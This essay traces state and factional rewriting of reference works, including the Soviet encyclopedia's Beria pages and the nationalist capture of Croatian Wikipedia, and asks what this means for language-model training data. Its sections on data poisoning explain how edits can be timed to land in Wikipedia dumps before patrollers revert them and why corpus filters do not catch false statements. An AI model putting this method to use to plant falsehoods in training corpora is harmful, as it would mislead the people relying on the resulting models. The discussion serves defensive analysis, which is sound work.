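# Government rewriting of encyclopedias and its lessons for protecting AI training data

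## How encyclopedia text reaches a language model

A reference work is a text that people consult for settled facts, such as an encyclopedia, a wiki or an official database. Few readers check it against other sources, so governments have a reason to care about its wording. Some have cut pages out of printed encyclopedias. Others have pressured Wikipedia's volunteer editors, made rewritten copies of Wikipedia, or put large numbers of pages on the web for search engines and AI systems to use.

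The same texts now also train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model learns from a corpus, a body of text that can run to trillions of words, and most corpora include Wikipedia. A change to an encyclopedia can therefore turn up in a chatbot's answer to someone who has never read the encyclopedia. Which of the tactics governments have used on reference works also work on training data? Which of the defences reference works have developed, such as public records of every edit, volunteer checking and independent archives, can protect training data?

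### Who can change a reference work

The publisher of a printed encyclopedia appoints editors, who commission articles from specialists and approve the final text. Once the volumes have shipped, the publisher can change the text only by issuing a new edition, a supplement or replacement pages. A government that controls the publisher also controls the next edition, but it cannot easily alter the old copies in libraries and homes.

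An official database or government website is just as centrally controlled but much less permanent. Agency staff can overwrite a page at any time, and visitors see only the current version. Unless the agency publishes a log of its changes or someone outside it saved a copy, readers cannot tell that the wording was different the day before.

A wiki is a website that its readers can edit. Wikipedia, the largest, has more than 65 million articles in over 300 languages and nearly 15 billion views a month, according to Wikimedia Enterprise (2026), the paid data service of the nonprofit Wikimedia Foundation. The foundation runs the servers, but volunteers write the articles and most of the rules. Each language edition has its own community, which elects volunteer administrators to block accounts and to delete or lock pages. No single office decides what an article contains. The text and software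 are also free to copy, so anyone can start a fork, a copy that other people then edit under other rules. The makers of Ruwiki did this in 2023 to create a version of Russian Wikipedia that complies with Russian law.

### One edit, from saving to revert

Suppose someone edits an article about a war, changing the number of civilian dead from 8,000 to 800. On most wikis, readers see the new figure as soon as the editor saves the page. The software also adds an entry to the article's revision history, the public record of every version of the page. According to Wikipedia's *WikiProject WikiFundi Content/Help:Page history*, the entry gives the date and time, the editor's username or internet address, and any note the editor left. Any reader can open this record and compare two versions side by side.

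The edit also appears in a list of the newest changes across the whole wiki, which Wikipedia's *Help:Recent changes* describes. Volunteers check this list, a practice Wikipedians call patrol, and have built software to help. PEN America's *The Wikimedia Foundation’s Crucial Spot on the Frontlines of the Disinformation War* names several of these tools, including ClueBot NG, a bot that looks for vandalism, and Huggle, a program that speeds up human review. A patroller who notices that the death toll has dropped by 90 percent without a source will revert the edit, restoring the earlier version. If the editor keeps putting the false figure back, an administrator can block the account or lock the page. The false version stays in the revision history, with its time and author.

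How long a bad edit stays public varies a good deal. Earlier research found that editors revert vandalism within a few minutes on average. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined edits to English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022 and found that about 32% of reverts came more than an hour after the edit they undid. They identified reverts by the wording of editors' notes, so the count probably mixes crude vandalism with ordinary disputes over content. Either way, the live article can be wrong for an hour or longer even when the system is working as intended.

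### From the article to the training set

Wikipedia does not allow web crawlers, programs that copy websites, to collect its live pages in bulk. Instead, it publishes dumps, which are dated copies of the whole encyclopedia that anyone can download. At the time of the study by Carlini and colleagues, the English edition produced dumps on the 1st and 20th of each month. Each took nearly a day, with parallel processes working through the articles in a fixed order. People who build training sets usually keep only the latest text of each article and drop its revision history.

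Encyclopedia text also reaches language models indirectly through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that includes the many sites that reprint, quote, translate or paraphrase Wikipedia. Common Crawl publishes monthly releases of roughly 2 billion items each, according to *Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab.

Raw web text is mostly unusable, and developers discard the greater part of it. The clearest public account is in *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its developers started with 104 Common Crawl releases holding 252.6 billion documents. They removed spam and adult sites with a blocklist, then documents that were too short, too long, too repetitive or too full of symbols, then everything that was not in English. That left 38.8 billion. Next came deduplication,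 the removal of repeated text:

- Deleting exact copies brought the number down to 12.8 billion.
- Grouping near-identical documents, and keeping from each group the one that the crawler had fetched most recently, left 9.8 billion.
- Cutting repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, such as page headers and footers, removed another 14% of the text and left 9.7 billion documents.

A small classifier then scored each document for quality. The developers sorted the pool into 480 bins by topic and score and drew the final mixture from those bins.

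No step in this sequence checks whether a statement is true. The scores depend on what a text looks like, so a false article in clean, explanatory prose has a good chance of passing. The second step of deduplication may well treat an encyclopedia article and a copy with two altered sentences as near-identical. If it does, it keeps whichever version the crawler fetched last.

The surviving text goes into pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model repeatedly predicts the next token. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token a little more likely. A statement that appears once in the corpus changes the weights slightly, but it has a much larger effect if it appears in hundreds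 of documents or in one document that the developers feed in several times.

### How much Wikipedia is in current training sets

Wikipedia's share has shrunk enormously as corpora have grown. The table sets two older training sets beside three recent ones.

| Model or dataset | Wikipedia's share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| BERT (Google, 2018) | over 75% of words | Carlini and colleagues |
| The Pile (2020) | 1.5% | Carlini and colleagues |
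| Nemotron 3 Nano (Nvidia) | 0.6% | Droste and colleagues |
| Soofi S (German consortium, 2026) | 0.2% in the first phase, 0.3% in the second | Droste and colleagues |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | 0.04%, with Wikibooks | *Olmo 3* |

Encyclopedia text makes up 2.5 billion of the 5.93 trillion tokens in the Olmo 3 mixture, while Common Crawl supplies 4.5 trillion. Judging by these numbers alone, an attacker would do better to publish web pages than to target the encyclopedia.

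The raw share doesn't account for how developers weight the text. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) list every source in the Soofi S corpus and how many times they repeated it. They included English Wikipedia, about 10 billion tokens, five times in the mixture for the first phase and twice more in the second. They left out over 4 trillion tokens of web text graded "medium" quality. They also repeated other sources they trusted: the best English web pages went in three times, and a scarce collection of good German web text more than eight times.

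Developers also tend to save encyclopedia text for late in pretraining. In the second phase of Soofi S, the learning rate falls, so each adjustment to the weights gets smaller, and Droste and colleagues argue that the best text helps most at that point. The Olmo 3 developers hold that small, valuable sources are better saved for a later stage than used in the first. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open multilingual model from Switzerland, lists 33 billion tokens of cleaned Wikipedia text in the last of five pretraining stages. If the model saw all of them, they made up about 2% of that stage.

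Encyclopedic text also enters training data under other labels. Droste and colleagues trained for five passes on a collection of synthetic text that includes Wikipedia-style rewrites of encyclopedic content, along with mathematics and competition problems. The collection made up 5.9% of their first phase, but they do not report the rewrites' share. A claim in one article can thus reach a model through the article itself, a machine paraphrase, and passages on websites that borrowed from it. Deduplication catches the verbatim copies but misses most of the others.

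Carlini and colleagues note that multilingual datasets tend to rely on Wikipedia more heavily than English ones do, and that the multilingual version of BERT was trained only on the 104 largest Wikipedias. There is far less good web text in Croatian than in English, so whoever controls Croatian Wikipedia controls a larger share of what a model can learn in that language.

People also use reference text to check other text. *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues, 2025) lists fact-checking and web search, along with language model training, among the applications that draw on Wikipedia. Researchers have also built question-answering datasets from it. An error in the encyclopedia can therefore appear both in a model's answer and in the material someone uses to check that answer.

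### Retrieval at answer time

A chatbot can use an encyclopedia article that was not in its model's training data. In retrieval, software searches the web or a database after the user asks a question, then gives the model the results along with the question, without changing the model's weights.

An edit takes months to reach a model through pretraining, which requires a dump or a crawl, a training run and a product release. Retrieval can pick up an edit almost immediately. Wikimedia Enterprise sells a file of every language edition, refreshed hourly, and a live feed of changes. Its customers include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity. According to Pew Research Center, crawlers, AI bots and other automated visitors viewed Wikipedia more than 88 billion times in 2025, roughly once for every two human views.

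Corrections also reach retrieval systems quickly. Once a patroller reverts the false death toll, the next retrieval finds the correct one, and a developer who distrusts a whole website can block it in an afternoon. Errors learned from training data can't be fixed as quickly. Developers can't simply remove a source from a finished model, though they can train the model further so that it stops repeating a particular claim. DFRLab therefore goes a little too far in describing a full retraining, at great expense, as the only way to get harmful content out of a model's weights.

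### Memorisation and data poisoning

Memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce a training text nearly word for word. DFRLab tested for it in Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. The researchers gave it the opening of a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT, which repeated a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model continued the article almost verbatim, which is good evidence that the text was in its training data. The test cannot show whether a chatbot built on the model would present the story as true. Common Crawl archived the page at least 17 times during 2023, but a page's presence there does not prove that a model trained on it, because Meta and other developers apply their own filters.

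Data poisoning means adding text to training data to change a model's output or behavior. The false death toll becomes an example if its author times the edit to land a few minutes before the dump process copies the article. A patroller may revert the edit on the live page half an hour later, but the dump will still contain the figure of 800, and so will every corpus later built from it.

Carlini and colleagues showed that such timing is feasible. The processes move through the articles in the same order and at nearly the same speed each time, so the researchers could predict when a given article's turn would come, usually to within about 30 minutes. From these predictions and the revert times, they estimated that an attacker could get false edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in a single dump. Of the 35 other language editions they examined, 22 were more exposed than the English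 one, with the highest estimate at 25.3%. They used only past records and made no edits themselves.

They also doubt that anyone could reach those percentages, since Wikipedia limits how fast an account can edit and bans vandals. Those defenses make it harder to attack the encyclopedia as a whole, but a government that cares about only twenty articles on one war would rarely trigger them. If a patroller caught its edit before one dump, it could try again at the next.

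## The Great Soviet Encyclopedia and the Beria pages

The Soviet government owned the publisher of the Great Soviet Encyclopedia, the country's standard reference work, so it had no volunteer patrollers to get past. The encyclopedia's three editions came out between 1926 and 1978. But when the government wanted Beria's biography removed from a volume that had already shipped, the publisher had to write to subscribers and ask them to cut it out. This is probably the best-known case of a government altering an encyclopedia, and people have retold it with small errors for decades.

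### How the party ran the encyclopedia

According to *Knowledge is Power* (Vladimirsky, 2019), a history of the encyclopedia that draws partly on party archives, the Bolsheviks had nationalized all 1,573 registered publishing houses in Russia by 1922. In 1924 a government decree created a publishing house called Soviet Encyclopedia. Its managers planned to finish 25 volumes by 1927. The first volume came out in 1926 and the last, the sixty-fifth, in 1947.

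Several Soviet committees had to approve each appointment, and department editors had to belong to the Communist Party. Party offices often sent in entries at short notice, and the editors could hardly limit the length of an article by a senior official. Libraries, universities and government offices had to subscribe to the encyclopedia, which guaranteed it an audience.

The title page of the first volume listed 14 editors, all Old Bolsheviks, who had joined the party before the 1917 revolution. The chief editor was Otto Schmidt, a mathematician and polar explorer, and the others included the prominent party leaders Karl Radek and Nikolai Bukharin. The encyclopedia had only reached volume 37 by 1938, when Stalin's purges were at their worst. When the final volume was delivered, the American magazine Time reported that the original names had disappeared from the title page until only Schmidt's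 was left. Soviet courts had sent Radek to prison and Bukharin to his death. Schmidt put together a new board that included Andrei Vyshinsky, who had prosecuted both men.

Vladimirsky finds that ten of the twelve department editors named in volume 1 "were repressed or died". That phrase covers natural deaths as well as arrests and executions, so it does not give the number of victims. Each volume printed its current list of editors, so anyone with the whole set could follow the changes.

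In June 1937 Schmidt wrote to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, that many biographies and articles on Soviet policy needed rewriting. He asked for a second edition as soon as possible and for exclusive powers of censorship for his board. He also proposed a special binding that would make it easy to replace ideologically incorrect pages. The publisher evidently never adopted it, since subscribers still needed a razor to remove pages sixteen years later.

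The government kept a tighter hold on the second edition. Its decree of February 1949 criticized the first edition for poor planning and for misstating the historical role of certain political figures. Contributors had to cite Marxist-Leninist classics even in the entry on animal husbandry. Under the new procedure, a subject editor approved each entry and sent it out for a second opinion. Other departments then read it, and an information department checked its names and dates against officially approved reference works. An editor signed off on each round. These checks would have caught a wrong birth date, but not a falsehood that the approved works shared.

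The second edition's volumes also carried no year of publication and no list of department editors, so readers could no longer see names disappear from one volume to the next, as they could in the first edition.

### The letter to subscribers

Volume 5 of the second edition went to print in September 1950. It contained an admiring biography of Lavrenti Beria, who had run Stalin's secret police, with his portrait on a separate sheet. Stalin died in March 1953, and his other heirs arrested Beria that summer. *Reaction in Soviet*, a press dispatch of the time on Papers Past, reports that the party newspaper Pravda called Beria an enemy of the party and the people on July 11. The new leaders had him executed in December.

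The publisher's letter does not seem to have mentioned Beria. Time reported on the letter the week after it arrived and quoted an English translation, in which the State Scientific Publishing House "recommends" removing pages 21, 22, 23 and 24 from Volume V, along with the portrait between pages 22 and 23. The old pages "should be cut out with scissors or a razor blade", and the publisher enclosed new ones. A second translation, in iBookBinding's *Soviet Censorship Bookbinding Tutorial*, a page for hobby bookbinders, also includes instructions to leave a margin when cutting and to paste the new pages onto it.

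Pages 21 to 24 are two leaves, printed on both sides. The publisher sent two leaves in exchange, which kept the numbering of the rest of the volume intact, but it had to fill four pages with text that belonged at that point in the alphabet. The new pages included pictures of the Bering Sea, which comes just before Beria in Russian, and longer entries on F. W. Bergholz, an eighteenth-century courtier, and the philosopher George Berkeley.

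### What later accounts changed

The quoted letter is good evidence for the volume, the page numbers and the razor blade, and two translations agree on all three. Later accounts are less reliable. Abraham Brumberg, who edited *Problems of Communism*, a journal of the United States Information Agency, placed the entry in "Volume II" and wrote that an article on the Bering Strait replaced it. The strait also appears in *When Facts Become Fiction* in the Los Angeles Times and in a report by the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL (2003).

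Vladimirsky gives the same pages as the letter but calls the new entry "Bering Channel", probably another translation of the Russian name for the strait. She describes it as four times as long as the Bering Sea entry that follows it. According to iBookBinding, the Bering Sea entry itself grew about tenfold and gained four photographs. Checking an altered copy of volume 5 could settle which entry was expanded.

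Vladimirsky's account of the timing is harder to accept. She presents the replacement as a response to the party congress of February 1956, at which Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin, and writes that subscribers had to send the cut pages back. But the University of California, Berkeley, library had received the new pages by April 1954, and neither translation of the letter includes a request to return the old ones. She may have combined the Beria letter with later replacements, since the editors revised many entries after the congress and published a supplementary volume in 1957.

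TheArticle's *The importance of being Bering* collects the memories of two engineers who were working in Budapest at the time. One recalls that his professor, Károly Simonyi, received a package in 1953 with orders to destroy the old pages, and inferred that Beria had fallen. If the package came after the execution, as iBookBinding's account implies, Simonyi could have read the news in Pravda months earlier. The other engineer remembers a 20-page entry and a replacement with half a page on Beria's crimes. Their memories are decent evidence that the letter reached Hungary, but poor evidence of its contents.

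Some versions of the story are plainly legend. Hidabroot, a Jewish religious website, says that special teams went from house to house to tear out the entry and paste in the new one. If such teams had existed, the publisher would hardly have needed to tell subscribers how to cut out the pages with a razor. The Los Angeles Times writes that the authorities "ordered" owners to make the cut. The letter only recommended it, although a Soviet citizen in 1953 might not have seen much difference.

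It is also unclear how often the publisher sent such letters. Vladimirsky treats the Beria pages as the most famous example of a wider practice but quotes no other letter.

### Why outsiders noticed

The letter showed every subscriber which pages the publisher wanted gone. Someone who had never looked up Beria now had a reason to read pages 21 to 24 before cutting them out. The letter also made the alteration news, because some recipients lived outside the Soviet Union.

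RFE/RL says that only a handful of party officials owned the encyclopedia. Vladimirsky gives a print run of 300,000 and a price of 55 rubles a volume, when the average monthly wage was around 800 rubles, which suggests far wider ownership. State orders guaranteed many sales, but individuals could also afford to subscribe.

Within the Soviet Union, the state had a more discreet way of dealing with unwanted books. The All-Union Book Chamber's *Сводный список книг, подлежащих исключению из библиотек и книготорговой сети* (1960) lists books to be removed from libraries and bookshops. Its title page shows that the Chamber printed numbered copies and sent them only to selected recipients. State-employed librarians could take a book off the shelf without telling readers. The authorities had no such control over encyclopedia sets in private homes or in California.

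Nobody seems to have counted how many subscribers followed the letter's instructions. Some did not, because iBookBinding notes that collectors now look for copies of volume 5 with the Beria entry still in place. Even the altered copies have a strip of the old paper near the spine, with the new pages pasted to it. Other Soviet reference works also survive unaltered. Collect Russia's *The Short Soviet Encyclopedia*, a dealer's advertisement, offers a set from 1937–1947 that still has entries on Beria and on Vasily Blyukher, a marshal who died in custody during the purges. The dealer calls the set a rarity, though he has an interest in saying so.

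Comparing an uncut volume with an altered one proves that somebody changed the text, but not which version is true. In this case neither was much use as history, because the original flattered Beria, a mass murderer, and the replacement left him out. Still, a reader who had both versions knew more than a reader who had only one.

### Excision, replacement and omission

The letter asked subscribers to cut out pages and insert new ones, and a censor can do either without the other. Excision, the removal of published text, usually leaves a visible gap on paper, such as a missing leaf, a jump in the page numbers, or a cross-reference that leads nowhere. Replacement hides the gap with other text, though it may leave an unusually long article on the Bering Sea.

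A publisher can also replace a page before any reader has seen it. Brumberg found two different biographies of Franklin Roosevelt in copies of the same volume of the Small Soviet Encyclopedia, a shorter work. The volume had gone to press on March 28, 1941, and the printers had not finished all 90,000 copies when Germany invaded on June 22. The earlier version calls Roosevelt a "spokesman of the American bourgeoisie", but the later one, written once the United States had become a friendly power, calls him an outstanding statesman. Moscow binders had removed the old pages and inserted new ones on browner paper. Subscribers received no letter about the change, and a reader with one copy had little reason to suspect it. Brumberg could prove it because copies of both versions had survived.

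Omission means leaving something out of a new text, so nothing has to be cut later. Time's *Who's Stalin?*, an early review of the Soviet encyclopedia's article on Stalin, complained that the article passed over his robberies. The article also credited him with a leading part in the Red Army's victories without giving Leon Trotsky, who had created that army, his due. The reviewer could spot these omissions only because he already knew the history from elsewhere.

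The same thing happened on a larger scale in 1982. *Stalin's purges omitted in new Soviet encyclopedia* (The Christian Science Monitor, 1982) reported that the newest edition of the official encyclopedia had dropped all mention of the mass purges, which the party had denounced in 1956. The brief report does not name the encyclopedia, but it was probably the one-volume Soviet Encyclopedic Dictionary. The same publisher released the second edition of that book in 1982, when the last edition of the Great Soviet Encyclopedia was already complete.

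Readers can discover that something is missing from such a book only by comparing it with an older edition or with a work that the government does not control. William Benton, the publisher of the Encyclopaedia Britannica, made such comparisons systematically in the 1950s. JTA's *Soviet Encyclopedia Says Israel Is Dependent on American Imperialism* reports that he had obtained 39 volumes of the Soviet encyclopedia's second edition, and that his office translated major articles to compare with Britannica's. The Soviet article on Israel claimed that Britain and the United States had provoked the 1948 war.

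As late as 1989, party ideologues were still pressing the editors to call Lenin "the great leader and teacher of the workers of the whole world", according to the Los Angeles Times. By November 1991 the party was banned and the editors could print what they liked, but they told the newspaper that they did not know what to print. They were unsure of the true figures for the collectivization of farms, or which of Stalin's associates to describe as organizers of mass repression. Andrei Zaitsev, who headed the history department, said of the truth that "we don't know where it lies anymore", and that historians did not know either. He sometimes could not find anyone able to write an entry. The editors hoped to publish a new multi-volume encyclopedia by the end of the century, probably under the name Great Russian Encyclopedia. A state-funded work of that name followed, but it closed in 2024 when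 the government stopped paying for it, according to Meduza's *The death of the ‘Wikipedia killer’* (2024).

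## Croatian Wikipedia under a group of nationalist administrators, 2011–2020

Volunteers controlled Croatian Wikipedia for almost ten years, and nobody has shown that a government ran the takeover. Even so, the group did roughly what a state censor might want to do to an encyclopedia, using the powers that normally protect a wiki. When the press exposed the group in September 2013, Croatia's education minister, Željko Jovanović, urged students to stop using the site, according to English Wikipedia's article on the edition.

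### Four editions for one group of languages

Croats, Serbs, Bosniaks and Montenegrins can mostly read one another's writing. Linguists often class their speech as one language with several national standards, though many speakers object to that. Wikipedia has four editions for these readers. Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2024), in *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, give their sizes, with monthly averages since 2016:

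| Edition | Opened | Articles | Active editors a month | Reading devices a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serbo-Croatian | January 2002 | 457,000 | 40 | 2 million |
| Bosnian | December 2002 | 90,000 | 44 | 1 million |
| Croatian | February 2003 | 213,000 | 181 | 4 million |
| Serbian | February 2003 | 662,000 | 318 | 4 million |

Most active editors make only a few changes. In 2014 fewer than two dozen people made more than 100 edits a month on the Croatian edition, so a group of friends could easily dominate its daily work.

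### How the group took control

Bureaucrats and checkusers matter even more than administrators to anyone who wants to take over a wiki. Bureaucrats appoint and remove administrators. Checkusers can see the internet addresses behind accounts, so they can find out whether one person is running several.

Former and current editors told Kharazian and colleagues that the founders of the Croatian edition gradually left between 2005 and 2007, and that a second generation of administrators replaced them. One of its leaders was for a time almost the only active bureaucrat. Newcomers could get a post only if they were on good terms with the inner circle. A second leader built a personal following and moved discussion to private channels on Discord and Telegram, where the group agreed on its positions before presenting them on the wiki.

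A steward, one of the elected volunteers who hold powers across all Wikipedias, said that this second leader had installed friendly administrators and two checkusers. One of the checkusers later fabricated data to clear him in an abuse investigation. A revision history lists accounts, and only a checkuser can connect several accounts to one person. Once the group held the checkuser role, the public record of edits was still complete, but other editors could no longer rely on it to judge how many people agreed.

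The group made heavy use of fake accounts. According to The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas*, the administrator Kubura used them to manipulate discussions and elections. Smallbones's *Croatian Wikipedia*, an article in the volunteer newspaper The Signpost, quotes Blablubbs, a volunteer who took part in the later case against Kubura, describing an "army of socks", short for "sockpuppets", the usual word for such accounts.

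The administrators blocked critics. One editor told Kharazian and colleagues that an administrator had cited a rule against hate speech to block someone for pointing out the site's far-right bias. Another said that administrators watched the list of recent changes for edits on subjects such as gay rights and deleted them over details of language or style. Volunteers elsewhere use the same list and powers against vandals. Many editors left, and each departure made it easier for the group to win the next vote.

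### The Jasenovac article

Jasenovac was one of the largest concentration camps in Europe during the Second World War. The Ustaše, a Croatian fascist movement that governed a Nazi puppet state from 1941 to 1945, ran it as part of a campaign that killed hundreds of thousands of Serbs, Jews, Roma and political opponents. The English, German, French and Spanish Wikipedias called Jasenovac a concentration and extermination camp. Kharazian and colleagues report that between 2017 and 2020 the Croatian article called it a "collection and labor camp". It also gave historians' counts of the dead the same weight as much lower figures from known deniers.

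Milekić (2018) reported in *Croatian-language Wikipedia* that the article defined Jasenovac as a simple labor camp. Telegraf's *The shame of Croatian Wikipedia*, a Serbian tabloid's summary of reporting by the Croatian portal Index.hr, adds that the article's first reference was an interview with Igor Vukić, who wrote a book arguing that Jasenovac was only a labor camp. The tabloid's headline claims that the article described a "relaxation resort". Neither of the other accounts mentions such wording, so the headline is probably an exaggeration.

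The altered article had footnotes and a range of estimates, like any other encyclopedia entry on a disputed subject. Neither a vandalism-detection bot nor the quality classifiers that developers run over training data would have flagged it. Catching the changes required someone who knew that Vukić was not a reliable source and could say so without losing the right to edit.

The group treated other subjects similarly. The Record reported that one article claimed Hitler had invaded Poland because Poles were committing genocide against Germans. Other articles played down the convictions of Croatian war criminals from the 1990s.

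Some of this text stayed up for more than a decade, and the Jasenovac wording for about three years. Virtually every dump of the Croatian edition from 2017 to 2020 must have contained the false description, so nobody had to time an edit to get it into one. Google's multilingual BERT model, released in 2018, was trained on the Croatian Wikipedia and other language editions, so its training data very probably included the altered article. A single article would have had little effect on the model, but the group had distorted hundreds.

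### How volunteers recovered the edition

Smallbones writes that editors had complained about the administrators since about 2007. In 2013 a Facebook page began publishing the most extreme articles, and the newspaper Jutarnji list put the story on its front page. Volunteers also opened a request for comment, a public discussion open to editors from any Wikipedia. It failed, as did several later attempts inside the Croatian edition.

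Evidence that Kubura had used fake accounts finally gave outsiders grounds to act. In November 2020, another request for comment ended in Kubura's global ban, which covers every site the Wikimedia Foundation hosts. Other administrators in the group lost their posts, and a few of the worst offenders were also banned.

Volunteers were discussing the ban while the Foundation was still planning its assessment of the Croatian edition, which began three months later. These dates contradict The Record's account, which credits the ban to the Foundation and presents it as the result of an investigation. Smallbones, responding to a reader, gave the volunteers "ten times all the credit" for ten years of trying with little help from the Foundation. The Foundation largely agrees, and its spokeswoman, Samantha Lien, told Al Jazeera for *Are Croat nationalists pushing a political agenda on Wikipedia?* that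 the Croatian community had removed the problem volunteers. Jan Eissfeldt, who led the Foundation's Trust and Safety team, conceded to Smallbones that the Foundation had not adequately understood the risks of dividing one language among several editions.

The Croatian editors then had to repair the articles. One told Kharazian and colleagues that he could now write about minority languages in Croatia, which the old administrators would have made impossible. Fighting vandalism left a newer administrator little time to write the rules the site still lacked.

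### The 2021 assessment

The Wikimedia Foundation published the 61-page *Croatian WP Disinformation Assessment* in English, Croatian and Serbian in June 2021. The Foundation had hired an outside expert, a native speaker of Serbo-Croatian who had studied organized disinformation for decades and who remained anonymous, presumably to avoid harassment. About a third of the document is findings and case studies of Croatian articles. The expert also looked at parts of the Bosnian edition and found signs of nationalist bias in the Serbian one.

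The expert concluded that the group had effectively controlled the Croatian edition from 2011 to 2020 and turned it into a source of propaganda. Its members believed that the edition belonged to the Croatian nation-state and should reflect patriotic, conservative views. They seem to have been "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies", in a phrase The Record quotes. Their articles matched the positions of a loose set of radical-right parties and movements, but this doesn't prove that any party gave them instructions. The expert also based the description "organised disinformation campaign" on a pattern of biased text that stayed unchallenged in many articles and all leaned the same way.

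The expert recommended that Croatian editors continue to rebuild their system of offices and rules, with outside help where needed, and that they choose administrators jointly with the Serbian, Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian communities. The expert also suggested exploring whether to merge all four editions again, but they were still separate in April 2026.

Smallbones also quotes the expert's criticism that the request-for-comment system had clearly failed to fix the Croatian edition and that editors had no adequate alternative. The expert considered this a significant weakness in how the whole movement governs itself. Eissfeldt said the Foundation would carry out further evaluations with volunteers, and it has since begun to build tools for monitoring editions at risk.

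The expert traced the takeover partly to the 2003 split. Separate editions for each nation let editors sort themselves by political outlook, and the new communities lacked the mix of opinions that makes consensus work elsewhere. But the Serbian and Bosnian editions came out of the same split, so it does not fully explain the takeover of the Croatian one.

### Why the neighbouring editions fared differently

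Kharazian and colleagues tried to explain that difference. They call the Croatian case governance capture, in which a small group takes over a community's offices and rules, then uses them against anyone who disagrees. The term comes from political economists' work on state capture, where firms or factions make a government serve their own interests.

The researchers interviewed 15 people between April and October 2022. Five had edited Croatian Wikipedia, four had edited Serbian Wikipedia, five worked across many editions, including stewards and a Foundation staff member, and one worked mainly on the English edition. The researchers used grounded theory, labeling what interviewees said and grouping the labels until an explanation took shape. None of the researchers speaks the wikis' languages fluently, so they interviewed in English and read the wikis' governance discussions through Google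 Translate. They arrived at three conditions.

The first is high value as a target, meaning that a wiki has many readers and a nationalist message will appeal to them. The Bosnian edition was small. The Serbo-Croatian one was nearly invisible, because search engines rank the national editions higher and few people call their language Serbo-Croatian. One Serbian editor described it as a home for "outcasts". The Croatian and Serbian editions were both attractive targets, so value alone cannot explain why only the Croatian one was captured.

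The second condition, limited openness in the early years, was absent on Serbian Wikipedia. One of its founders said that he had made anyone who edited for a month an administrator, and anyone who stayed for two months a bureaucrat. Nationalists could qualify as easily as anyone else, but in practice the policy gave these positions to people who disagreed with one another. One editor said that liberals and right-wingers were split about evenly, and another said that neither camp ever got the upper hand.

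The third condition is informal, personal rule. Serbian Wikipedia had a written procedure for removing administrators and detailed rules on when they could block someone. Only accounts that were at least three months old and had made enough recent edits could vote, which made fake accounts less useful. The Croatian page on administrators still had no removal procedure in June 2021, and a blocking policy was only a draft in October 2022. One editor compared the old administrators to medieval lords. Serbia also had a registered Wikimedia chapter, a local nonprofit that runs projects and outreach. Chapters rarely interfere in articles, but a takeover is harder to hide when outsiders are paying attention.

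In the resulting model, a valuable wiki faces the highest risk of capture when it has both closed leadership positions and informal governance. The risk is moderate if it has only one of these faults and low if it has neither. Few people would bother to capture a wiki of little value, even a badly governed one.

### How far the explanation holds

Four editions is a small sample, and the main comparison is between only two, Croatian and Serbian, because the Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions are poor targets under the model. Croatian and Serbian Wikipedia differ in both openness and formal rules, so the interviews cannot separate the two effects. Serbian also has more native speakers, about 7.3 million to Croatian's 4.9 million, and a larger community is harder for a clique to outvote.

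The evidence is also retrospective. The interviewees knew in 2022 which edition had been taken over, and people tend to remember early warnings once they know a disaster took place. A founder of the Serbian edition supplied much of the account of its good start, and some of the account of what went wrong in the Croatian edition. Kharazian and colleagues wrote to two former Croatian administrators who had reportedly played key roles, but neither replied.

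The missing rules may be partly a result of the takeover. Administrators who block their critics have no reason to write a blocking policy, and the June 2021 page that Kharazian and colleagues cite shows the rules as the group left them. The revision histories of the rule pages would make this fairly easy to test. If the Serbian rules were already much stricter in 2006 or 2007, before the Croatian group was in full control, the argument that missing rules contributed to the takeover would be much stronger.

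Other wikis offer some support for the model. Editors of Azerbaijani Wikipedia documented abusive blocks, fake accounts, decisions made in private WhatsApp and Facebook groups, and slanted articles on the Armenian genocide. The Foundation's 2021 bans on Chinese Wikipedia point to government pressure, which Kharazian and colleagues acknowledge their model leaves out. Bri and Bayer (2024), in *Croatian takeover was enabled by "lack of bureaucratic openness and rules constraining*, a review for The Signpost, write that Chinese editors kept a single edition for several regions, with automatic conversion between scripts and a policy against regional bias. They wonder whether the same choices would have protected Serbo-Croatian Wikipedia, a question the interviews did not cover.

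The neighbouring Wikipedias probably also had some of the same problems. In 2021 a group of Bosnian academics told Al Jazeera that administrators of the Bosnian edition were deleting their work, sometimes within seconds, and had banned three of their five accounts. One complaint was about whether to list people as Bosnian or as Bosniak, Serb or Croat, which editors can disagree about in good faith. A more serious complaint was that articles played down massacres of Bosniaks. Al Jazeera heard only from the academics and the Foundation, which passed the complaint to volunteers.

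When Bri and Bayer's review appeared, a reader commented that Serbian Wikipedia "absolutely did not escape a similar fate". On March 30, 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation globally banned at least six of its editors. *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias* (Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier, 2026) reports that three of them were administrators, two of whom were also bureaucrats. Three more administrators then gave up their posts. The Serbian magazines Vreme and Radar had already accused the edition of nationalist revisionism and of wording that favored the government.

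This doesn't prove a second capture. The Foundation gave no public reasons, and an experienced Serbian editor told Bluerasberry and colleagues that the six did not appear to be connected and included both supporters and opponents of the government. Kharazian and colleagues would expect such a mixed group on an open wiki. But if the Foundation did act against organized revisionism, that revisionism happened on the edition with the open offices and the written rules. The six editors' contributions are still public, so anyone who reads Serbian can check the articles.

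## Chinese Wikipedia, the 2021 bans and Baidu Baike

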